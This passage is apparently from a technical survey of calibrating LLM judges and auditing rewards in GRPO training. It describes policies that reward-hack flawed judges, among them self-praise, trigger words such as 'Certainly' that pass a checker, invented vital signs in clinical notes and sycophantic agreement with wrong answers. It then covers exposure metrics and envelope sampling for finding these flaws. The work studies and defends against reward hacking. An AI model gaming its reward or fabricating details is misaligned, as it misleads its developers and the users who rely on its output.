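In the last row, the judge's bias differs from reply to reply, and neither step of GRPO can undo this uneven distortion. The damage is small here but was much larger in the earlier group that included D.

A judge that is too generous on some prompts and too strict on others therefore does little harm within GRPO, provided its bias is the same for every reply to a given prompt. The bias does more harm when a developer compares scores across prompts or adds the score to another reward. The arbitrary offsets of a Bradley-Terry reward model cause the same problem when scores are compared across prompts.

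### A correction with two parameters

Platt scaling corrects a judge's scores with a slope $a$ and an offset $b$, applied to the log-odds:

$$r=\sigma\big(a\,\operatorname{logit}(p)+b\big),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A slope below 1 pulls scores towards the middle, which suits an overconfident judge, and a negative offset lowers them all. For example, a slope of $a=0.5$ and an offset of $b=-0.5$ correct a score of 0.95 to 0.73. The original score corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, or log-odds of 2.94. Halving the log-odds and subtracting 0.5 gives 0.97, which corresponds to odds of about 2.6 to 1, or a score of 0.73.

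To find $a$ and $b$, a developer labels some replies as correct ($z=1$) or wrong ($z=0$) and minimizes the log loss $-\sum[z\log r+(1-z)\log(1-r)]$. For the ten replies above, the fit is $a=0.59$ and $b=-0.89$, which turns 0.9 into 0.6 and 0.3 into 0.2. It matches the observed shares of correct replies exactly only because two parameters can always fit two distinct scores. With three correct replies out of five, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 15% and 95%.

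As long as $a$ is positive, the correction never changes the order of the replies, so it can't put A above D. It does change the gaps between their scores. With D's score set to 0.99, because the log-odds of 1 are infinite, and with $a=0.5$ and $b=-0.5$, D drops to 0.86, A to 0.55 and C to 0.33. D's lead over A was about half of A's lead over C before the correction, and is larger than A's lead over C afterward. A correction that improves scores on average can therefore increase the credit for the one reply that the judge gets badly wrong.

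Isotonic regression is a more flexible correction that can fit any function that never decreases. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compared several corrections on the pooled scores of language-model judges and found Platt scaling the most robust default. Isotonic regression overfitted when the pooled scores took only a few distinct values. Beta calibration, a regularized alternative, had a lower log loss on one of the datasets, and the paper recommends it where there are enough labels.

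The parameters have to come from the judge being used. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) took a slope of $\sqrt3$ from earlier work, on the theory that language models hedge their forecasts too much. Applying that slope to forecasts that didn't need it worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

### SCRIBE: a lookup table of success rates

When a judge gives only a few distinct grades, a table can replace the formula. *SCRIBE* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems and use tools. The method splits each attempt into subgoals, such as drawing a conclusion from a set of bounds. It looks up a rubric written for each kind of subgoal, and GPT-5-mini uses that rubric to grade the model's work from 0 to 3.

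For each type of subgoal, Jiang and Ferraro then record how often attempts with a given grade went on to complete the whole task. They raise the reward for a 2 if attempts graded 2 succeed about as often as attempts graded 3, and lower the reward for any grade whose attempts succeed less often than the grade suggests. The rewards stay in the same order as the grades.

Suppose that for one type of subgoal, attempts graded 0, 1, 2 and 3 succeed 20%, 35%, 78% and 80% of the time. Evenly spaced rewards would increase as much from grade 2 to 3 as from grade 1 to 2. Rewards from a table based on these success rates would barely increase from grade 2 to 3. This correction changes what GRPO learns because it changes the relative spacing of the rewards.

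Final success is an imperfect label for a single step. An agent can complete a subgoal perfectly and fail later, or succeed on an easy problem despite poor steps. A grade's success rate therefore partly measures how hard the problems were. The table would also need nearly 1,700 success rates, one for each grade in each of the 424 clusters of mathematical steps that SCRIBE ended up with, and the method redraws the clusters every 1,000 training steps.

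SCRIBE raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on MATH500 from 89.1% to 95.8%, compared with 92.3% when the same judge graded individual steps without the rubrics. Jiang and Ferraro didn't test the method without the lookup table, so it's unknown how much the table contributed to the gain. To check the rewards, they read 100 graded subgoals and found no systematic disagreement with the judge. They also had the judge regrade 20 fixed subgoals per task type five times during training. Only two grades changed, which rules out drift but not mistakes the judge makes consistently.

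Their reward was a weighted sum of the subgoal grades (0.3) and the correctness of the final answer (0.7). With a weight of 0.5 on the grades, MATH500 accuracy was 91.0%, and with 0.7 it was 82.7%, worse than before training. GRPO's normalization cancels only a rescaling of the total reward, so the scale of each part still matters. Doubling all the grades would have the same effect as raising their weight from 0.3 to about 0.46.

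### Calibration depends on the policy

A judge's calibration error is an average over the collected replies. If we use true quality in place of the share of correct replies, the judge's error in the running example is 0.19 under the starting policy, 0.24 after training at α = 0.2, and 0.82 after training at α = 0.05, where most replies are D. The error changes even though the judge gives each reply the same score throughout.

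Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore measured calibration during training, on the policy's own answers. Both work for FuturixAI, the company that built the judge they tested. The judge, a model with 26 billion parameters, reads a problem and a solution without the reference answer and returns a probability that the final answer is correct, without generating any text. Because judges tend to favour an option for its position, they ask the question with the options in both orders, average the two results, and then apply Platt scaling.

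The training runs used a correction fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from four other models. The abstract mentions calibration "with about a hundred labels" because the paper shows that about a hundred are enough on some fixed test sets. The fit used in training was $a=1.036$ and $b=-0.556$, which mostly lowers the scores. For example, a raw score of 0.8 becomes 0.71.

They used this reward to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, for 100 steps of GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. Other runs changed only the reward. One used a conventional judge, which had the same underlying model, question and calibration procedure but took its score from the next-token probabilities of the two options. Another used random rewards, because earlier work had found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when the rewards are random.

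| Reward | MATH500 accuracy | At least one of four attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | 85.2% |
| Random | 72.8% | 85.8% |
| Conventional judge | 75.5% | 88.4% |
| FuturixAI's judge | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| Reference answers | 76.9% | 89.2% |

Random rewards added 0.65 points, which is within the noise, so the rest of the improvement came from the information the rewards carried about the answers. FuturixAI's judge matched the reference answers to within about 1.8 points either way.

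On the 25,600 answers sampled in each run, its calibration error was 0.074 and its Brier score 0.077, compared with 0.141 and 0.106 for the conventional judge. The resulting policies differed by only 1.3 points (95% interval −0.5 to 3.1), so roughly halving the calibration error had no clear effect on the policy.

Both judges were too strict on average, FuturixAI's by 0.04 to 0.06 and the conventional one by 0.09 to 0.13, and these gaps account for most of their calibration errors. Subtracting the group mean removes any part of the gap that is shared by all the answers in a group. In 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so there was little to learn from either judge. The two judges ranked answers about equally well, with AUCs of 0.956 and 0.943.

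The experiment also doesn't show how much calibration contributed, because both judges had a Platt correction and no run used the scores of FuturixAI's judge without one. It does show that this judge's scores work well for training this policy.

The evidence is also limited because Agnihotri and Kapoor ran each reward only once, only on mathematics, and with a judge about fifteen times the size of the policy. They saw no sign of reward hacking, but 100 steps is too short a run to reveal an exploit that develops as slowly as self-praise did in CHERRL.

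### Where the calibration broke down

They also trained the policy on only the 1,758 problems it had solved in at most three of eight attempts. On these problems, the judge's mean score was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The calibration error rose to 0.11, and the judge's scores were now too high.

A change in the share of correct answers could explain much of this. Suppose the judge's scores for correct answers, and its scores for wrong answers, are distributed as before. By Bayes's rule, the right offset then changes by exactly as much as the log-odds that an answer is correct:

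$$b_{\text{new}}=b+\operatorname{logit}(\text{new share correct})-\operatorname{logit}(\text{old share correct})$$

Of the answers used for the fit, 36% were correct. With 17% correct, the offset should fall by 1.01, and an answer scored 0.5 should get 0.27. The same reasoning explains the strictness on the full training set, where the untrained policy solved two thirds of the problems in at least half its attempts. As a policy learns to get more answers right, its judge's correction therefore goes out of date.

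The policy trained on hard problems reached 74.1% on MATH500, and one trained on the same problems with the reference answers reached 75.3%. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the gap to overconfident scores, but a higher average score does no harm in GRPO if it raises the whole group equally. The judge also ranked answers less accurately on these problems, with an AUC of 0.89. The reward differed too, because it gave wrong answers partial credit for the steps before the first error. Correct answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, about half of which was partial credit by the paper's figures. Each policy had only one run, so the 1.2-point difference may also be chance.

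They suggest refitting the correction on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems but haven't tried it in training. A test on fixed data supports the idea. The table shows calibration errors in four other subjects, without correction and with the correction fitted to mathematics.

| Subject | FuturixAI's judge, before → after | Conventional judge, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.096 → 0.074 | 0.094 → 0.115 |
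| Following instructions | 0.086 → 0.075 | 0.199 → 0.300 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.118 → 0.088 | 0.100 → 0.110 |
| Programming | 0.162 → 0.142 | 0.211 → 0.233 |

In every subject, the borrowed correction helped one judge and hurt the other, so a developer can't assume a correction will transfer. In programming, answers that FuturixAI's judge scored above 0.9 were right only 74% of the time. Using a hundred labels from programming itself reduced the judge's error to 0.090.

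### A judge tuned on fifteen examples

Another way to correct a judge is to rewrite its instructions until its ratings match a set of reference ratings, but this can overfit just as a formula can. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a judge that rated the code in software directories from 1 to 5. After its instructions were tuned on 15 directories, its ratings exactly matched the reference ratings for 80% of them. With the same instructions, they matched for only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the full set includes the 15, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%.

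Some of that drop may come from errors in the reference ratings. Senior engineers rated only 15 of the 54 directories. The other ratings came from a language model that Wahi had tuned to within 0.3 points of the engineers' ratings on average, so for most of the set the figure measures agreement between two models.

Wahi made six attempts at improving the instructions, with agreement measured on all 54 directories:

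| Round | Change | Exact agreement | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum ratings for memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum ratings for another kind of leak | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the rating | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Four rounds of rubric edits brought no improvement. Wahi concludes that constraints on a judge's output work better than advice about what to value, and a judge that has to give its reasons first is plausibly less likely to invent them afterwards. But the evidence is thin, since round 6 matched 28 directories and the original rubric matched 25.

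An early version of this tuning failed by producing, in effect, the constant judge from the first table. The program that rewrote the instructions replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder, so the judge's output contained no ratings and the scoring software filled in a 3 for everything. Because 3 was closer to the typical human rating than the judge's earlier, scattered 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the empty rubric as its best version. Checking whether the judge still rated good code above bad would have caught this.

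### Overconfident policies

Even a reward with no errors can train a policy to overstate its confidence. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. The confidence the policy states with its answer doesn't affect the reward, so training doesn't push it to be accurate.

According to *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), researchers measure a policy's confidence either from the probabilities of the tokens in its answer or from a number that the policy writes. The two measures can differ.

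In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used the written number. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HotpotQA questions and removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of them to make many answers uncertain. The table includes their alternative reward, RLCR, and the results on six other question sets.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
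|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model estimating confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

When the policy was trained with a reward for correctness, its calibration error equaled its share of wrong answers, which was 37% on HotpotQA and 46% on the other questions. A policy that claimed to be about 100% sure of every answer would have the same error. The untrained model was also overconfident. During training, its calibration error fell on HotpotQA because more of its confident answers were right, but rose on the other questions.

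Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, rewarded an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for flattery and found no statistically significant change in its calibration. The reward was 1 for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt and −1 for contradicting it, plus a bonus for sounding certain. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the calibration error was 0.097 for the untrained model, 0.099 after ordinary training on correct answers and 0.103 after the flattery training (p = 0.38 against the untrained model).

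So the experiment didn't find the collapse named in its title. Sahoo also applied a correction similar to Platt scaling, which left the flattering model with an error of 0.042 and the conventionally trained one with 0.037. Sahoo treats the difference as a trace of the flattery reward that the correction couldn't remove, but the untrained model was worse than both, at 0.060. The training may have been too weak, since the model often corrected the planted answers when Sahoo tested it beforehand. Sahoo measured confidence from token probabilities, and a policy can learn to write in a more certain tone without changing those probabilities.

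### Rewards for honest confidence

RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) subtracts a Brier term from the reward for correctness. The policy writes an answer and a confidence $q$, and with $z=1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, it earns

$$R=z-(q-z)^2$$

A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and with 10% confidence −0.01. One might worry that the policy would learn to give obviously wrong answers with zero confidence, since it could then always predict the outcome. If the answer is correct with probability $p$, the expected reward works out as

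$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The best confidence is $q=p$, which gives an average reward of $p^2$, so answers more likely to be right score higher. Damani and colleagues prove that other bounded proper scoring rules also work if their weight is small enough, but the logarithmic score doesn't. With that score, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, while an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns −0.19 on average. An honest answer averages more than 0 only if that chance is above about 65%.

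RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error there. A second model trained to estimate confidence did almost as well, but the developer has to run two large models. On unfamiliar questions, RLCR's calibration error was still 0.21. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that the reward encourages calibration but doesn't guarantee it, so a developer still has to measure calibration on new data.

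GRPO's division by the standard deviation can undermine this incentive. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained policies to predict the probability of an event and rewarded them with the log-likelihood of the observed outcome. On data from gene-editing experiments, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model ended with a calibration error of 0.292 under ordinary GRPO and 0.036 without the division. Its accuracy was about the same, at 67% with the division and 68% without it.

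The problem arises because all the predictions in a group face the same outcome. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time and the policy's predictions cluster around 0.7. When the event happens, the rewards $\log q$ lie close together. When it doesn't, the rewards $\log(1-q)$ are more spread out. Dividing by the spread magnifies the lesson from the usual outcome and shrinks the lesson from the surprising one. For predictions clustered closely around $q_0$, the prediction with the highest average advantage is no longer $p$ but the $q$ that satisfies

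$$\operatorname{logit}(q)=\operatorname{logit}(p)+\operatorname{logit}(q_0)$$

With $p$ and $q_0$ both at 0.7, the best prediction is 0.84. Once the policy has moved there, the best prediction is 0.93, and it continues to rise towards certainty. Bereket and Leskovec found the same result in a simulation with known probabilities, where the policy ended at the highest available prediction for events with a probability above one half and at the lowest for the rest. The same calculation with a Brier reward gives the same formula.

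*AlphaBet* (2026), which trains agents to forecast events with several possible outcomes, proves that the distortion can also make predictions too cautious, and that subtracting only the mean preserves the right target. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), removing the division improved a Llama model's score for expressing its uncertainty faithfully by an average of 0.06.

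The policy can learn only from the confidence levels it states, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. If a model writes 95% or 100% every time, no sample shows that 40% would have received a higher reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

Computing any of these rewards requires knowing whether the answer was right. For open-ended requests, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, trained the policy to predict the grades that a judge, GPT-5.4, would give its reply for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Their method alternates reinforcement learning with supervised training on the judge's actual grades, and the supervised part changes only how the policy predicts grades. With 160 training examples, agreement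 between predicted and actual grades on Arena-Hard rose from 0.517 to 0.609, where 1 is perfect. A version of RLCR adapted to this task reached 0.547 with about 31 times as many examples.

A developer could use such predictions to decide when to pass a request to a stronger model. But the predictions are calibrated to the judge's scores, so a policy trained this way on the judge in the running example would learn to predict full marks for D.

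## Auditing and repairing the reward before training

Neither a Platt correction nor a KL penalty changes the judge's ranking of D above A. The direct remedy is to find replies like D before the main training run and change their scores. This takes six steps:

1. Sample replies from the starting policy and group the wrong ones by pattern, such as self-praise.
2. Run the judge on wrong replies of each pattern and record how often it accepts them.
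3. Estimate from these two rates which pattern training will reinforce.
4. Have experts label a small set of replies, chosen to include rare ones that the judge overrates.
5. Correct the judge, for example by rewriting its rubric.
6. Repeat the audit on new replies with the corrected judge.

### Exposure

Training can reinforce a flawed pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it. Suppose a share $p$ of the policy's replies show the pattern, and the judge accepts a share $f$ of those, which is its false-positive rate on the pattern. If each training step samples $N$ replies, the expected number of rewarded flawed replies per step is

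$$\text{exposure}=N\,p\,f$$

With 256 replies per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of replies and fools the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1, the expected number of replies per step that fool the judge. A pattern that appears in 0.5% of replies and fools the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of 1.2. Testing the judge alone would make the second pattern look more dangerous, but the first earns rewards almost three times as often.

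*Which Loopholes Get Found?* tests whether exposure predicts what a policy will exploit. To measure $f$, the researchers took one fixed example of each pattern and submitted it to the judge as the answer to each of 471 math problems. To measure $p$, they sampled 4,000 replies from the starting policy, about 5% as many as a training run uses.

### A test with planted flaws

The study covered 14 patterns of degenerate answers with no real mathematical work. The policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never produced them on its own. To make it produce them, the researchers began 33 of the 36 main runs by fine-tuning it on its own correct answers, with some replaced by degenerate ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The researchers rotated these shares between seeds so that a pattern's frequency didn't depend on how readily the judges accepted it.

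They then ran GRPO for 300 steps against one of seven judges, each of which compared the policy's answer with a reference answer. For each pattern, they measured the share of test answers that showed the pattern and passed the judge despite being wrong. They counted the pattern as exploited once that share had risen by at least 5 points in two consecutive evaluations.

The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure, but that pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six and the highest frequency in only two. Exploitation began earlier when exposure was higher, at a step roughly equal to 280 divided by the exposure. In these runs, the policy never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92.

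A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether policies would exploit it. Policies exploited one judge that was 97.9% accurate in all three of its runs on hard problems. The model it was fine-tuned from was only 93.3% accurate, but the same starting policies exploited it in one run of three.

The researchers also made predictions for ten further runs before training. In six of these, they planted only two patterns, chosen so that exposure predicted the policy would exploit one first and either frequency or the false-positive rate predicted the other. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six. In the other four, they blocked one pattern with a rule, as a developer might patch a known flaw. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in three of these four runs. In two of these runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had originally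 exploited first. This delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps before the policy exploited another pattern instead.

Exposure doesn't predict what happens after the first exploit. In six runs, the policy later took up another pattern, and the judge accepted each new pattern more often than the first. Once an exploit fills most of a group, its replies have an advantage near zero, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can become more common.

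### Why hard prompts matter

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None happened on problems it had solved five to seven times. GRPO's normalization helps explain this. If the reward is 1 or 0 and the judge accepts a share $m$ of a group of eight replies, each accepted reply gets an advantage of

$$A=\sqrt{\frac{7(1-m)}{8m}}$$

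An accepted reply gets 2.47 if it is the only one in its group, but 0.54 if five others pass too. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of replies to hard problems and 61% to 67% of replies to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had about 2.6 times the advantage on hard problems. (The hard and easy sets also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.)

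The judge also rejects some of the flawed replies, and these get a negative advantage. If $m_0$ is the share of all the starting policy's replies that the judge accepts, the expected push towards a pattern is proportional to

$$p\,\frac{f-m_0}{\sqrt{m_0(1-m_0)}}$$

This score is positive only if the judge accepts the flawed pattern more often than it accepts a typical reply. A flaw that passes 60% of the time gains on hard problems, where about 20% of replies pass, but loses on easy ones, where about two thirds do. The score also picked the right pattern in all 12 runs. It separated exploited patterns from unexploited ones with an AUC of 0.993, compared with 0.974 for exposure and 0.937 for the false-positive rate alone.

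The running example shows why the subtraction matters. If we treat the judge's scores as chances of acceptance, C has an exposure of 0.28 × 0.4 = 0.112 per reply and D only 0.02. A developer who looked only at exposure would fix C. But the judge accepts 61% of replies on average, so the second formula gives −0.12 for C and +0.02 for D. These signs match the effect of training, which removes C and reinforces D.

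### Flaws that nobody planted

Before the 14 patterns were planted, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 replies showed any of them. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the exposure would have been below 0.03, about 70 times too low. The three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation. The study therefore shows that exposure can rank flaws that a policy already produces fairly often, but not that these flaws would emerge in ordinary training. Its evidence comes from one small policy on one kind of task.

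Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied naturally occurring flaws in the tests that check short Python programs. The original tests, about three per task, let some wrong programs pass. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model before training and counted those that passed the original tests but failed a larger set of about 105. This count predicted which tasks would reward such programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

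The false positives raised the training reward by 8.4 points but did little harm. Their share didn't grow over 400 steps. On new tasks, the model trained with the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower than one trained with the larger set, and the 95% upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points. The harm was probably small because each wrong program passes only the tests for its own task, so training has no general habit to reinforce. Repair also took little work. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of reward errors, reports that fixing the 18 worst sets of tests removes about half of the reward for false positives.

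A flaw that the policy can exploit on every prompt can be far more harmful. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) altered a checker for decimal arithmetic to accept any answer containing a certain word. With a correct checker, the policy reached 85.6% accuracy. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, because wrong answers containing it also earned full reward. When the word was "python", accuracy collapsed to 0.6%, because the policy began to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number.

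Egashira and colleagues found that training can collapse even if the checker's false-positive rate starts very low. Gupta and Joshi report that the loss of accuracy instead followed the word's initial frequency multiplied by the advantage of replies that contained it. This is close to the second formula above, although the two studies used different tasks and models. The policy didn't exploit a word that worked only half the time, because the advantage was too small.

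### Which replies to label

An audit by pattern covers only the patterns the developer thought to list. Expert labels can reveal others, but only if the experts see replies that contain them. The table shows how likely a small batch of labels is to include D.

| Replies drawn from | Share that are D | Chance that 20 labels miss D | Labels for a 95% chance of finding D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 2% | 0.67 | 149 |
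| Policy optimized against the judge at α = 0.2 | 10% | 0.12 | 29 |
| The same at α = 0.05 | 78% | under 0.001 | 2 |

A trial run against the uncorrected judge makes the judge's worst error easy to find. The developer labels the replies from this run, corrects the judge, discards the trial policy and trains again from the start.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse this choice. For a single prompt, let $q$ be the true quality, $r$ the corrected reward and $\rho$ the distribution from which the developer draws replies to label. Let $J$ be the KL-regularized objective with true quality as the reward, and let $\pi_q$ and $\pi_r$ be the optimal policies for $q$ and $r$. The regret, which is how much worse $\pi_r$ does than $\pi_q$, has the bound

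$$J(\pi_q)-J(\pi_r)\ \le\ \frac{1}{2\alpha}\;\max_{t,\,y}\frac{\pi_{r_t}(y)}{\rho(y)}\;\operatorname{Var}_{\rho}(q-r)$$

where $r_t=(1-t)\,r+t\,q$ moves from the corrected reward to the true quality as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. (They write β for 1/α.)

The variance measures the error that remains after the correction, averaged over replies like the labelled ones. It ignores a constant offset, which is harmless. The maximum, called the coverage factor, is large if some policy reached during training often gives a reply that $\rho$ rarely includes. An error on such a reply barely affects the average but has a large effect on training.

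In the running example, training on the uncorrected judge at α = 0.05 makes D 39 times as common, so labelling replies drawn from the starting policy gives a coverage factor of 39. Drawing the replies from the policy at α = 0.2 instead reduces the factor to 7.7. The bound falls from 28 to 10, but the actual regret is 0.86, so the bound is useful for choosing which replies to label and of little use for predicting the damage.

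### Envelope sampling

The coverage factor depends on the true quality, which nobody knows in advance. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore consider every reward within a set distance of the judge's. For each reply, they find the highest probability that any of the resulting policies gives it, and they draw replies for labelling in proportion to these maxima. They prove that this distribution, called the envelope, minimizes the worst-case coverage factor.

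If $s$ is the probability of a reply under the policy optimized against the judge, its weight in the envelope is

$$\frac{s}{s+(1-s)\,e^{-\sigma(s)/\alpha}},\qquad \sigma(s)=\min\!\left(\frac{M}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}},\ S\right)$$

The constant $M$ limits how much the rewards may differ from the judge's on average, and $S$ limits how much that difference may vary between any two replies. The envelope includes more of the replies that the judge-optimized policy rarely gives, so it can also reveal good replies that the judge underrates. In the running example with α = 0.2, $M=0.5$ and $S=1$, each of the four replies gets about a quarter of the draws, and 20 labels miss D only 0.4% of the time.

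To sample from the envelope, a developer draws replies from the judge-optimized policy and keeps each with probability

$$\frac{e^{-S/\alpha}}{s+(1-s)\,e^{-\sigma(s)/\alpha}}$$

Here this keeps about 6% of the Ds and 1% of the As, so getting one reply to label takes about 39 draws. That is practical because only the labelling needs an expert. In one of the paper's simulations, however, keeping one reply would take about 240,000 draws. The alternative is to fine-tune a model with a bonus for rare replies, which worked in small problems where every reply could be listed. Dandapanthula and colleagues haven't demonstrated it for a language model that writes free text.

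### Invented vital signs

Their main experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments. The judge, an 8-billion-parameter model, scored how complete each note was, which rewarded made-up details. In one appointment, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal, but the note listed a blood pressure, a pulse and other exact values, and the judge gave it 18 out of 18.

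To repair the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the judge's rubric after seeing eight labelled notes from the starting policy, the judge-optimized policy or the envelope. The researchers then trained the starting policy with DPO on the corrected judge's scores. The table shows the results after 64 updates, with 192 notes for each trained policy.

| Source of the eight labelled notes | Quality (0 to 1) | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Unsupported claims per note |
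|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.589 | 15.1% | 6.7 |
| Judge-optimized policy | 0.680 | 0.5% | 3.6 |
| Envelope | 0.666 | 2.1% | 4.6 |

The untrained model scored 0.651 for quality and invented three or more vital signs in 1.6% of notes. After 128 updates, the policy trained with labels from typical notes scored 0.563 and invented that many in 19.8% of notes, while the policy trained with envelope labels scored 0.658 and did so in 1.0%. The repair therefore prevented the decline, but training barely improved the notes.

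All the new rubrics barred the judge from rewarding unsupported claims. Those based on envelope notes set the lowest mark for any invented number, while those based on typical notes only capped or reduced the mark.

The labels came from GPT-5.6 Terra because the researchers couldn't get physicians to review thousands of notes. The same model measured the final quality, so any consistent error in its judgments would affect both the repair and the test. An earlier version of the experiment, with different models throughout and Claude Opus 4.8 as the reference, gave a similar result in its single run. After a repair based on typical notes, 17.4% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs, compared with 0.2% after a repair based on envelope notes.

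### Agreeing with a wrong answer

In the other experiment, a user asks a trivia question and tentatively suggests a wrong answer. The researchers deliberately made the judge sycophantic by telling it to reward agreement with the user. They allowed only two replies, the correct answer and the user's, and computed the optimized policy from the exponential formula at α = 0.25. To repair the reward, they replaced the judge's score with the true score for every labelled answer.

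The starting policy gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and optimizing against the unrepaired judge raised this to 37.7%. The table shows the share of wrong answers after the repair.

| Labels drawn from | After 64 draws | After 256 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 37.4% | 33.5% |
| Judge-optimized policy | 22.7% | 4.8% |
| Envelope | 20.3% | 2.1% |

The 58 questions had only 116 possible answers, so many draws repeated an answer that already had a label. A developer who stores labels wouldn't need to label those answers again. With 58 different answers labelled, the error was 36.9% for the starting policy, 21.6% for the judge-optimized policy and 19.4% for the envelope.

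In both experiments, most of the benefit came from labelling replies that optimization had made common, and the envelope's extra weighting added little. For the clinical notes, the weighting added little partly because the researchers set the sampler to keep about 80% of the draws. Across three runs, the two methods had 17 of their 24 labelled notes in common.

The envelope was clearly better only in simulations where the judge overrated four rare replies by very different amounts. The judge-optimized policy converged on the most overrated reply, so its labels repaired that error but missed the other three. Regret was about 4.0 without repair and stayed above 3.4 with those labels, while 64 envelope labels reduced it to below 0.2.

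### Repairing the running example

Suppose the developer finds D among the labelled replies and adds a rule that a wrong answer gets no reward for self-praise. D's score then drops from 1.0 to 0, and the other scores don't change.

| Temperature α | True quality before the repair | True quality after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.99 |

Stronger optimization now improves the policy instead of making it worse. The judge's scores for A and C are still wrong, but it ranks the replies correctly, which is enough at a low temperature.

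A correction can fail because it is too small. If the new rule lowers D's score only to 0.9, D still scores higher than A, and at α = 0.05 the policy produces D 32% of the time, with an average quality of 0.67. Lowering D's score to 0.8, the same as A's, raises average quality to 0.93. The rubrics that only reduced the marks for invented vital signs may have failed for the same reason.

The example also makes the repair look easier than it is, because D is a single reply and real self-praise can be worded in many ways. Correcting the score of one labelled reply doesn't correct the others, so the new rule has to cover self-praise in general without penalizing correct replies that sound confident.

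### Checking again, and relabelling in rounds

A repaired judge needs a new audit because it may have other flaws. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge fine-tuned on answers known to fool it. During GRPO, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the repair prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets. A new search still found answers that the repaired judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Whether these answers matter depends on how often the policy produces them, so the new audit has to measure both that rate and the acceptance rate again. It also needs new labels, since a rubric rewritten to fit eight notes will look good on those eight.

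Finding no serious errors in a small sample of labelled replies is weak evidence that they are rare. If 20 replies contain none, the serious-error rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

The established alternative is to relabel in rounds: the developer trains for a while, collects fresh human comparisons on the current policy's replies, retrains the reward model and continues training. Dandapanthula and colleagues say this takes a lot of labour and time, but they don't measure how much. By a simple count, repairing the judge once takes a trial run, one batch of labels and a final run, while five rounds of relabelling each take a batch of labels, a retrained reward model and a period of training.

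The two approaches are closer than this suggests, since labelling replies from the judge-optimized policy amounts to a single round of relabelling. A developer still has to decide how many rounds to run. If the judge overrates several patterns by different amounts, each round is likely to uncover only the worst one left, whereas the envelope is meant to uncover them together. But later rounds can catch flaws that the policy develops during training, which an audit of the starting policy can't.

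Adding correct rewards is an inefficient substitute for repairing the faulty ones. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using a correct checker on every tenth step delayed learning instead of letting it plateau. Preventing a collapse required a correct checker on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the word that triggered the error.

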